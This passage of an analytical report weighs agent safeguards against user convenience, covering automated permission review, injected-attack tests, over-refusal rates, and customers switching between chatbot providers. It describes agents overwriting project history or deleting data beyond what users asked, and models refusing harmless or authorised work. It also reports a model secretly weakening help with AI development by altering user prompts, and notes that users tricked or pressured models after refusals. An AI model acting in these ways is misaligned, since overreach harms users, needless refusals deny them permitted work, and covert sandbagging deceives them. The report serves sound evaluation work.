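These figures measure the conflict between safety and convenience within one product. With the first stage alone, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would have about 17 of them wrongly blocked, and would soon reach the limit of twenty blocks and hand the session back to the user. With both stages, it would have fewer than one wrongly blocked, but adding the second stage also more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through.

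The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for an action that overwrites the project's history. Misreadings of what the user meant are also what users push back on most when they see a plan. Anthropic says it found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this problem without making the classifier worse overall.

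### Results from real work

Anthropic compared manual approval with automated review in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. A similar gap appeared at every level of severity.

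These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often ordinary work goes wrong. If automated review led to more flags over trivial matters, its percentage would fall without anyone being safer. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when a session touches production systems. Such sessions can do the most harm no matter who approves the actions. The bias could also run the other way, because sessions under automated review tend to last longer and so have more chances for an accident. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use it, which probably excludes many of the most cautious companies. The comparison is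 consistent with automated review being safer, but it can't establish how much safer.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, ran a harder test. In a two-week project, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvement is general. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so neither miss rate describes everyday use. The test also had no human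 comparison group.

Anthropic commissioned a second outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models under automated review, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's equivalent mode. Automated review accounts for little of Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode. Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against an older Claude model and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

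The evidence on productivity is thinner. The 25% lead in pull requests among business users of automated review may come partly from people who run several agents at once. They gain most from fewer interruptions, so they would tend to adopt automated review first, and they would submit more work in either mode. A count of pull requests also doesn't show whether each was as large or as good as before. The time between interruptions measures friction more directly, and Vorwerck puts it at nine times what it was under the previous default. At Nuro, a self-driving company, an engineer started an agent at ten in the evening and found three pull requests the next morning. That work could not have happened with permission prompts, though the example doesn't show how automated review affects average output.

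### Tests by outsiders

Researchers with no stake in Anthropic's sales have reported less favorable results. In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with clear goals but deliberately vague limits on what the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. Automated review missed 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all actions that changed something were of kinds it doesn't examine. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

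Ji and colleagues say their result differs from Anthropic's 17% because of the workload and does not contradict it. They tested an early version on the cases that are hardest for it, and Anthropic has since strengthened it. Their result still matters to ordinary users, because people often give vague instructions. The agents that Qu and colleagues tested also overstepped more often when instructions were vague.

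*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) compared Anthropic's automated review with four defenses from academic research on 97 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. It measured how much each defense let the agent do beyond what the task required, weighted by the harm that could result. A score of 0 means the defense refuses every unneeded action, and 1 means it allows them all. The table gives the results with Sonnet 5 making the decisions for every defense.

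| Defense | Unneeded power left open | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's automated review | 0.30 | −3.4 | 1.3–2.5% |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | −11.3 | 5.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | −21.6 | 32.3% |
| Progent | 0.10 | 0.0 | 13.3% |
| AC4A | 0.11 | −35.1 | 29.4% |

Anthropic's product interfered least with legitimate actions but left roughly three times as much power available to the agent as the other products did. That is a sensible choice for a company whose customers can switch to bypass mode, and it fits a design meant to stop serious harm but allow merely unnecessary steps. The comparison is rough because the tasks didn't involve coding and Sharma and colleagues could score Anthropic's system on only part of the test. One of these researchers works at Microsoft, which sells a competing coding agent.

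Progent's results are the most encouraging in the table. It writes a list of permitted actions for each task and tightens it as the work proceeds. It left open a third as much power as Anthropic's system did and completed as many tasks as an agent with no defense, even though it refused more legitimate actions. If that result carries over to coding, a stricter check need not reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

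### Sandboxes and fixed rules

A sandbox reduces the number of permission decisions rather than improving each one. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's default setup, in which the agent can usually change only the current workspace, has no network access, and must ask before going beyond these limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment.

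Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but an automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

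OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of test cases in which an agent overreached. This is close to the 89% in Anthropic's study, but the tests differ and OpenAI used invented cases. OpenAI also has a product to sell. The reviewer's 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that users had already approved. If those users were approving requests out of habit, the reviewer's agreement with them is weak evidence of good judgment. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that testers misled the reviewer and that it does not guarantee security.

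A sandbox protects only what lies outside it, so it would not have saved the credentials in the tidy-up experiment by Qu and colleagues, where the file was in the folder that the agent had permission to change. Sandboxes also take work to maintain. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Writing and maintaining such a policy is easier to justify for a large firm, where it serves thousands of employees, than for a freelancer.

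Fixed rules offer certainty where a company can state in advance what must never happen. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the safety requirements in three tests of specialized agents, such as one that handles airline bookings. Ordinary software checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and nearly all of those needed only a simple check, such as refusing to cancel a flight that has already departed. When the rules were only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing those rules in software eliminated the violations, and the agents completed as many tasks or more, perhaps because a refused action gave them clear feedback and a chance to try again.

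A coding agent does too many things for anyone to list every forbidden action, but a few firm rules still help. Engineers at Nuro prohibit the most dangerous deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health set automated review not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't want an agent speaking for him.

### Where safety and convenience still conflict

Automated review is safer and less trouble for users who approve prompts by habit. It gives users in bypass mode much more protection but adds a few false positives. These two groups appear to include most Claude Code users, so an agent with automated review is at little disadvantage to a permissive rival on this constraint. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, its task completion rate was 3.4 percentage points lower.

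People who no longer answer prompts can delegate more work, which could offset some of the safety gain. In Anthropic's study, testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and automated review let through 11%. At those rates, a user would have to delegate nearly eight times as much equally risky work before automated review allowed more dangerous actions in total. A 25% rise in output is far below that, but an engineer who goes from one supervised agent to four running all night might reach it, especially if the true miss rate for vague tasks is closer to what Ji and colleagues found.

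Only users who read prompts carefully and users whose mistakes would do serious damage still face a real choice. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which brings back interruptions where an accident would do the most damage. These interruptions are tolerable if such changes are a small part of the day and the agent shows clearly what it is about to do.

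Vague instructions are harder to handle because no check can recover an intention the user never expressed. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clean up the old branches and then goes home. The agent could delete the shared copies and risk destroying a colleague's work, or keep them and risk leaving the job half done until morning. Asking before the programmer leaves would resolve the ambiguity in seconds, if the agent can tell by then that it will need the answer.

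## How refusals affect satisfaction and continued use

Users can't switch off refusals as they can permission prompts, so someone whose request is refused has to reword it, give it up or take it elsewhere. It matters a lot to the provider whether the user dislikes the refusal but carries on, abandons the conversation and comes back the next day, or cancels the account. Researchers have mostly measured the first two outcomes, and mostly in chatbots.

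### Why a simple comparison misleads

A simple comparison of how often users continue after a refusal and after an answer can overstate how many users leave because of refusals. People who make risky requests differ from people who ask for a recipe. Many may be testing the model and would have left after one reply, whatever it was.

Estimates of how refusals affect continued use can be far off if they ignore what users asked. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined conversations with Koala-13b, an early open chatbot. Users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after another reply, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked. In one set of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, refused users seemed 2 points more likely to continue, but the adjusted estimate showed they were about 5 points less likely.

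A company could avoid the problem by refusing some requests at random in an experiment, but it would then have to answer requests it would refuse under its own policy. A business that builds on another company's model can't run this experiment because it doesn't control the refusals. It could switch models, but that would also change quality, speed and price.

### The same request, refused and answered

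Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev's method relies on this randomness. If chance alone decides which users get a refusal, they can be compared with users who get an answer, much as in an experiment.

The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from a research website where people tried different models, and WildChat from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI models. Kireyev kept only prompts that an automated moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, because refusals are concentrated among them. Another model then classified whether the chatbot's first reply was a refusal. The outcome measured was whether the user sent another message.

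One prompt asked for an episode synopsis in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. It appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4. The model refused nine times and complied once. Such exact repeats are too rare to support a whole study, so Kireyev also matched prompts that were nearly identical in meaning and risk.

Matching discards every conversation that has no close partner. Kireyev's main estimate uses all of them, with the help of two predictions for each conversation:

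- *e*, the chance that the model would refuse this prompt;
- *m*, the chance that the user would send another message if the model answered.

For each refused conversation, the method subtracts *m* from what actually happened (*Y*, which is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not). If *m* is too high for risky prompts, this step blames the refusal for a prediction error. The method therefore checks *m* against conversations in which the model did answer, giving more weight to prompts that it was likely to refuse, and removes the error it finds:

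effect = [sum over refused of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered of *w* × (*Y* − *m*)] ÷ number refused, where *w* = *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

Statisticians call this "doubly robust" because, given enough data, only one of the two predictions has to be right. If *m* is accurate, there is almost no error to remove, and if *m* is wrong but *e* is accurate, the weighted correction cancels the error.

In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, *m* was 0.293 and the user sent nothing more, so the conversation contributes −0.293. In the answered one, *m* was 0.371 and *w* was about 0.99. That user also sent nothing more, which suggests that *m* was too high, so the correction adds about 0.37. Summing these contributions over 36,410 conversations and dividing by the 5,943 refusals gives a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

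These estimates assume that refused and answered users don't differ in other ways. Small differences in wording could undermine that assumption. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble in 89% of calls when the gamble came first, but in 1% when the sure outcome came first. Two prompts that a matching program rates as nearly identical may therefore have very different chances of refusal, and the people who write them may differ too. Kireyev repeated the matching for two GPT-4 versions using only pairs of prompts with almost the same wording, and the estimates barely changed. A hidden difference would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn six of the 13 main results, but the other seven are easier to overturn.

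### What the logs show

Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and conversation sample. Thirteen of those combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table, "general" and "risk-selected" refer to two samples of WildChat traffic.

| Model and sample | Change in users who continued (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risk-selected | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
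| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risk-selected | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risk-selected | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risk-selected | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, risk-selected | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
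| GPT-4o-mini, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risk-selected | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b without chat training, LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risk-selected | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The first seven models show a statistically significant loss, and the other six show no clear effect. When Kireyev used a different model to judge which replies were refusals, the loss for Vicuna-13b was no longer statistically significant, but the other six losses remained significant.

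Some of these losses look small in percentage points because many users would have stopped after one reply anyway. Kireyev's analysis of labeling errors implies that in the seven significant cases, refusals ended between 24% and 51% of the conversations that would otherwise have continued. For GPT-4o in the risk-selected sample, only about 10% of refused users would have continued after an answer, so a loss of 2.9 points is more than a quarter of those users.

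The six unclear results differ in precision. For GPT-4.1-mini, the data rule out a loss much larger than 0.7 points. For GPT-4o-mini in the risk-selected sample, the data are compatible with anything from an 11.5-point loss to a small gain.

The logs run from 2023 to mid-2025, so they cover none of the models people use for agents today. Among the three GPT-4 versions, the loss shrank with each release, possibly because users got used to refusals, but the confidence intervals overlap and each version had different users. Many people on both websites were enthusiasts and testers who paid nothing, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

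The method also works worst on the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, so predictably that it left few answers to compare with the refusals. Kireyev's estimate for it was a loss of 24.5 points, but it could have been anywhere from 13 to 36. The same problem would arise with Fable 5's near-total block on biology queries at launch, because the method depends on comparing blocked requests with near-identical ones that got through.

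### From a lost message to a lost customer

A user who sends another message after a refusal may not be satisfied. Kireyev had a model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of those with text, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model with a sizable apparent gain, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused.

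A user's silence is just as ambiguous, because users may leave after a good answer has finished the job or after a refusal with their problem unsolved. Two models with the same continuation rate could therefore differ greatly in how satisfied their users are.

Users who leave a conversation may still use the service. One WildChat user submitted the same yes-or-no question twice in a month, abandoning the conversation in which the model refused and continuing the one in which it answered. Kireyev's method counts the refused conversation as a loss, even though the provider had not lost the user. In the largest sample, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once.

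Averaged over all traffic, refusals reduce continued use only slightly. Refusals of risky prompts made up 3.6% of GPT-4o's conversations in the general sample, and each lowered the chance that the user continued by 7.6 percentage points. Together they reduced the overall share of users who continued by less than 0.3 points. But a provider with a safeguard like Fable 5's could lose most of its biologists with little change in its overall numbers.

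Repeated failure probably matters more than a single one, but the evidence that Kireyev cites on long-term abandonment is indirect. In a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Li and colleagues, about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. Those figures cover only the people who left, not those who had the same failures and stayed. Bank customers can also usually phone the bank instead of using the chatbot.

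### Votes and ratings

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees replies from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 of these contests. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds, including safety and legality, won 8% of the time, and refusals because the model lacked the ability or information to answer won 16%.

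The 8% figure includes contests where the other model also refused or hedged. Ethical refusals won only 4% of contests against an ordinary answer. Both models received the same prompt, so this comparison avoids the problem that Kireyev had to correct for. It is also about as hard a test as a refusal could face, because the other model's answer is already on the screen and choosing it takes no effort. A paying customer has to find another service, which might also refuse.

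Ethical refusals won somewhat more often when they were longer or engaged with what the user had asked. Longer refusals also did better in Kireyev's logs. For GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, short refusals lost 16.6 points and long ones lost 9.6. However, models may write longer refusals to different kinds of requests, so neither result proves that adding words helps.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested different ways of refusing in an experiment with 480 people. They gave participants an innocent or harmful motive to act out and showed them replies ranging from flat refusal to full compliance. Flat refusals got the worst ratings, and explaining the refusal or suggesting an alternative helped only a little. "Partial compliance", which offers general information without usable detail, lowered every favorable measure, including willingness to use the model again,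 by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants still preferred full compliance, whichever motive they had.

The partial replies in this study included no notice that anything had been withheld. That may be acceptable for a chatbot asked about a sensitive subject, since a reader can see that the answer is vague. An agent that did a third of the work without saying so would mislead its user about whether the job was finished. It could instead do the permitted parts and list what it left out, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that version, and users might rate an explicit list lower.

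The frequency of refusals also matters. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. These refusals expressed a lack of knowledge, not a safety concern. Adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

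Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. They also considered the answers from a system that sometimes refused no more accurate than those from a system that always replied, so providers can't count on users to see caution as a sign of quality.

Yet the groups did not differ detectably in their overall opinion of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who preferred the system that never refused. The experiment made it easy to resent a refusal without turning against the product, because participants were rating answers to someone else's questions for about 17 minutes and lost nothing when the system declined.

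Users can also switch to another provider for some requests and stay for the rest. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same website, by then called LMArena, to model which systems people would choose if they knew that some might refuse. Commercial models refused more but kept larger simulated market shares because their answers were better, while weaker open models competed successfully for risky prompts. These shares are based on votes, not sales, but they suggest that a strict provider with a better model would lose some of a customer's tasks before it lost the customer entirely.

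### Correct refusals and false positives

A count of lost conversations doesn't distinguish refusals that prevent some harm, such as turning away someone planning a cyberattack, from refusals that protect nobody, such as turning away a virologist doing ordinary work. The provider gives up revenue in both cases, and both users may see the same message. Kireyev's risky prompts include obvious attempts at misuse as well as the *Encanto* story, so the losses come from both kinds of refusal.

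Pasch separated them roughly by running the refused prompts through a moderation tool. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds, many of which concerned topics such as jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of votes and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. Users were more forgiving when a refusal had an evident reason, but they still seldom preferred it.

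Zheng and colleagues found that participants acting out a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals than those acting out an innocent one. Both groups used prompts that sounded harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, so the refusal may have seemed unreasonable even to someone pretending to have bad intentions. More accurate refusals would spare innocent users but would not become popular with the people who still receive them.

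How often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the material. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues and found refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often newer models refuse harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older collection, but 15.2% to 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Less familiar mistakes remain common even though developers have largely fixed the familiar ones.

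Refusals often come from a separate classifier rather than the model itself. On another set of harmless prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. The studies of phrasing apply mainly to the model's own refusals. When a classifier blocks a request before the model replies, the user gets a standard notice, so training the model to decline more gracefully has no effect on these refusals.

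### Refusals in the middle of a task

When a chatbot refuses, the user has usually lost only the time it took to type a question. But an agent may have worked for hours before it reaches a step that it refuses or a classifier blocks. If the refusal ends the task, everything that depended on that step is late, and a user who left the agent running overnight may not find out until morning.

Long tasks also give a safeguard more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly refuses one harmless step in a thousand, independently, and every refusal ends the task. A single question then has a 0.1% chance of failing, while a 200-step task has an 18% chance. So an error rate that chatbot users would barely notice could make an agent unreliable.

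In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, a refusal in Claude Code ended the trial immediately, with no retry. Trials ended this way most often because Claude Opus 5 refused on cybersecurity grounds. Passing the work to another model did not always help. In a protein-assembly task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 was already handling every request, and it refused too.

Earlier refusals can also make an agent more likely to refuse ordinary tasks later in the same session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by placing refusals in an agent's history and then giving it ordinary tasks. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks when its history contained no refusals, but 14.8% when it contained 20. Another small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, never refused more than 1%, so the problem affects some models much more than others.

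Mistaken refusals can lead users to weaken protections they would otherwise leave alone. While preparing the benchmark *1GC-7RC* (2026), researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted outside code and refused to edit them, which stopped all progress. They added a note to every agent's instructions saying that the files were its own and that it should ignore any internal reminder suggesting otherwise. This solved their problem, but a user who routinely adds such a note will also be telling the agent to ignore the reminder when the files really are untrusted.

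*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement of agents' refusals. It includes several versions of each task, which use the same tools and similar steps. One version looks risky but is authorized, and another looks routine but involves something forbidden. A good agent would finish the first and stop at the second. The table shows six of the 17 systems tested.

| Model | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
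|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Grok-4.5 | 52.0% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The two Qwen rows show what a permissive competitor can offer. The uncensored version completed more than twice as many of the authorized tasks as the standard version, but it also let through about a third of the forbidden ones, compared with 2.6%. Security testers and others whose legitimate work often looks dangerous would have a strong reason to choose it. Other users would gain much less, because Yang and colleagues wrote these tasks to look alarming. Some tasks also went unfinished because of ordinary mistakes.

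Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 were equally safe on the forbidden tasks, but Kimi K3 completed twice as many of the authorized ones. Much of GPT-5.5's shortfall on authorized tasks therefore added no safety on this test. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten systems, it raised completion of the authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safe handling of the forbidden ones by 5.4. A provider that makes this kind of improvement can keep its safety constraint and give customers less reason to leave.

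These agent tests record what the software did but not how its users responded, and the chat results are not a substitute. Kireyev's method covers only the first reply in a conversation, because later replies depend on earlier ones. Near-identical pairs of agent tasks would also be hard to find, because the tasks involve private files and long histories. The ratings come from people who had put almost no time or effort into the exchange.

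The greater loss from an interrupted task would make users angrier, but they could either stay with the agent or switch to a rival. Someone who has spent weeks setting up an agent may put up with an occasional refusal that would drive a casual chatbot user away. A coding agent, however, leaves its finished work on the user's computer, so when it refuses the last step, the user can open a rival agent in the same folder and ask it to do only that step.

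## When users change provider, and in which direction

A switching cost is whatever a customer has to spend or give up to change supplier. It is small for a chatbot, since the user can open a rival in another browser tab. An agent takes more effort to replace, because its user may have written permission rules, connected it to email and databases, and taught it their preferences. Providers try to make it easier for users to leave their rivals. For example, by March 2026 Claude could import the memories a new user had saved with another provider.

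Many people don't have to choose between providers because they use several competing services at the same time, which economists call multi-homing. Willison (2026), the developer who questioned Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, subscribes to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone with two subscriptions can take a task that one provider refuses to the other and keep using both.

### What a second subscription changes

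Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a permissive agent and is considering a stricter one at the same price. The stricter agent's work is worth ten cents more per task. But it refuses 5% of the programmer's 400 monthly tasks, and each of those 20 tasks is worth $5.

- If the programmer can have only one agent, the stricter one adds $38 of better work and loses $100 of refused work. The programmer chooses the permissive one.
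- If the programmer can have both, the stricter agent gets 380 tasks and the permissive one gets 20. The second subscription adds $38 of value for $20, so it is worth paying for.

If the refusal rate doubled to 10%, the stricter agent would still add $36, and the programmer would keep it. If its quality advantage halved to five cents a task, it would add only $19, and the programmer would cancel. The strict provider is therefore more likely to lose this customer through a modest loss of quality than through a large rise in refusals. The figures are invented and assume that the stricter agent's advantage is spread evenly across tasks. A security researcher who wants the better model mainly for the tasks it refuses has little reason to pay for it.

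The provider may not notice the lost tasks. Under a flat monthly fee, its revenue stays the same, and it saves the computing power the refused tasks would have used. If it charges by use, it loses the income from those tasks but keeps the account. Over time, though, the customer may get used to the rival and start giving it ordinary work too.

Multi-homing therefore helps a strict provider keep customers, but it also weakens the protection that a refusal gives other people, because a second agent may do what the first refused. In a trivial example from The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026), a collection of users' complaints, the free version of Claude declined to draw Sonic the Hedgehog because the character is under copyright, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all drew it. A second subscription does not help with tasks that every leading provider refuses.

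### How many people use several services

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven chatbots in late 2025. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two services and 52.9% had used at least three. The question covered the previous six months, so the figures also include people who had dropped one service for another.

Awan and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of volunteers, mainly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity, and nearly 80% of them used a chatbot daily. Apptopia, which estimates mobile app use, found that only one in five AI users had several AI apps in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That figure excludes people who use their second service in a browser. The share of the general public using several services probably lies between the two figures, and the share of programmers is likely to be closer to the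 survey's.

Use of multiple chatbot apps is also lopsided. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief, estimated in June that 65.8% of Americans who used the Claude app also used ChatGPT's, up from 58.3% in January. Only 3.7% of ChatGPT's app users also used Claude's. Most Claude app users therefore already have the market leader's app to turn to when Claude refuses a request.

Some people stay with a provider out of habit even when leaving is easy. In the survey, people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who started with another service rated it at 2.82. Part of that gap may exist because people who began with ChatGPT and disliked it had more time to drop out of the sample.

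### Choosing a service for its content policy

Awan and colleagues asked users to rate nine possible reasons for adopting each service. Content policy was the top reason for adopting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, though only 26 Grok users answered. They rated content policy 3.69 out of 5 on average, higher than users of any other service did.

Content filtering was also the second most common frustration, raised in 15.3% of 170 written answers, behind invented facts at 22.4%. These complaints were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. Yet those two services had average satisfaction scores of 3.78 and 3.80, compared with 3.50 for Grok. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that filtering had made users less satisfied with the stricter services.

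Grok's share of chatbot app use rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later, according to Apptopia data that Fortune published. By March 2026 its share had slipped to 13.5%, and its daily users in the United States kept falling until August. They recovered slightly that month, when xAI released Grok 4.6, a new model aimed at long-running agents. So a permissive rival can win a substantial minority of users, but Grok differs from its competitors in more than content policy. A better model seems to have helped it more in August than permissiveness had since February.

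### Complaints about Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

In March 2026, security researchers told The Register, a technology news site, that they were leaving Claude because it kept mistaking their legitimate work for attacks. Complaints grew in April after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new classifier to enforce its usage policy. Developers filed more than 30 reports of mistaken refusals that month on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with two to seven per month before that, according to AllMind AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain*.

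SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes refusals of material that included Russian-language prompts, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching exercises. Some customers whom Anthropic had approved for security work found that the approval had no effect when they connected to Claude through their own software. In *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware*, a Hacker News post, a subscriber paying $200 a month described an agent that began each task by noting that the user's own file was not malware. It also refused to work on a program for reading web pages, treating the work as an attempt to bypass security.

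Thirty reports are very few for a widely used product, though most annoyed users never file one. The jump is better evidence of a change than of how many people it affected. Claude was also growing quickly. Its share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rose from 10% in March to 13.1% in April. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that Anthropic also passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, by the payment company Ramp's count. More people were arriving than leaving, but totals like these could easily hide the loss of a small group such as security researchers.

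The backlash in June was about concealment. Fable 5 openly sent flagged requests about biology or cybersecurity to a weaker model. But its system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that it would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced AI systems without telling the user. The methods included altering the user's prompt, according to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

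Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, calling the policy "anti-science", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers connecting through their own software would receive a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company kept the restriction itself and warned that users might see more false positives while it adjusted the classifiers. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction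 entirely.

A second subscription doesn't help users who can't tell that the first agent has limited its answer. They can try another agent within a minute of an open refusal, but they may spend days building on a deliberately poor answer. Users who know this can happen also have reason to suspect every disappointing answer, including the 99.97% that the safeguard never affected. The concealment hurt Anthropic's customers and added little protection beyond what an open refusal could provide. Anthropic dropped it and kept the part of the safeguard that it considered important.

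It is hard to tell whether the episode lost Anthropic any customers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes how the US government restricted access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, over fears that hackers would misuse it. The model returned with stricter safeguards, according to AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*. Claude's daily app users in the United States peaked in June and were 12.4% lower by August. In August alone they fell 7.0%, while the category excluding Microsoft's Copilot fell 3.4%. Annoyance at the safeguards, the suspension, or the end of a fad could each explain some of the decline. The app figures are also weak evidence about people building AI systems, since few of those who chat with Claude on a phone are doing so.

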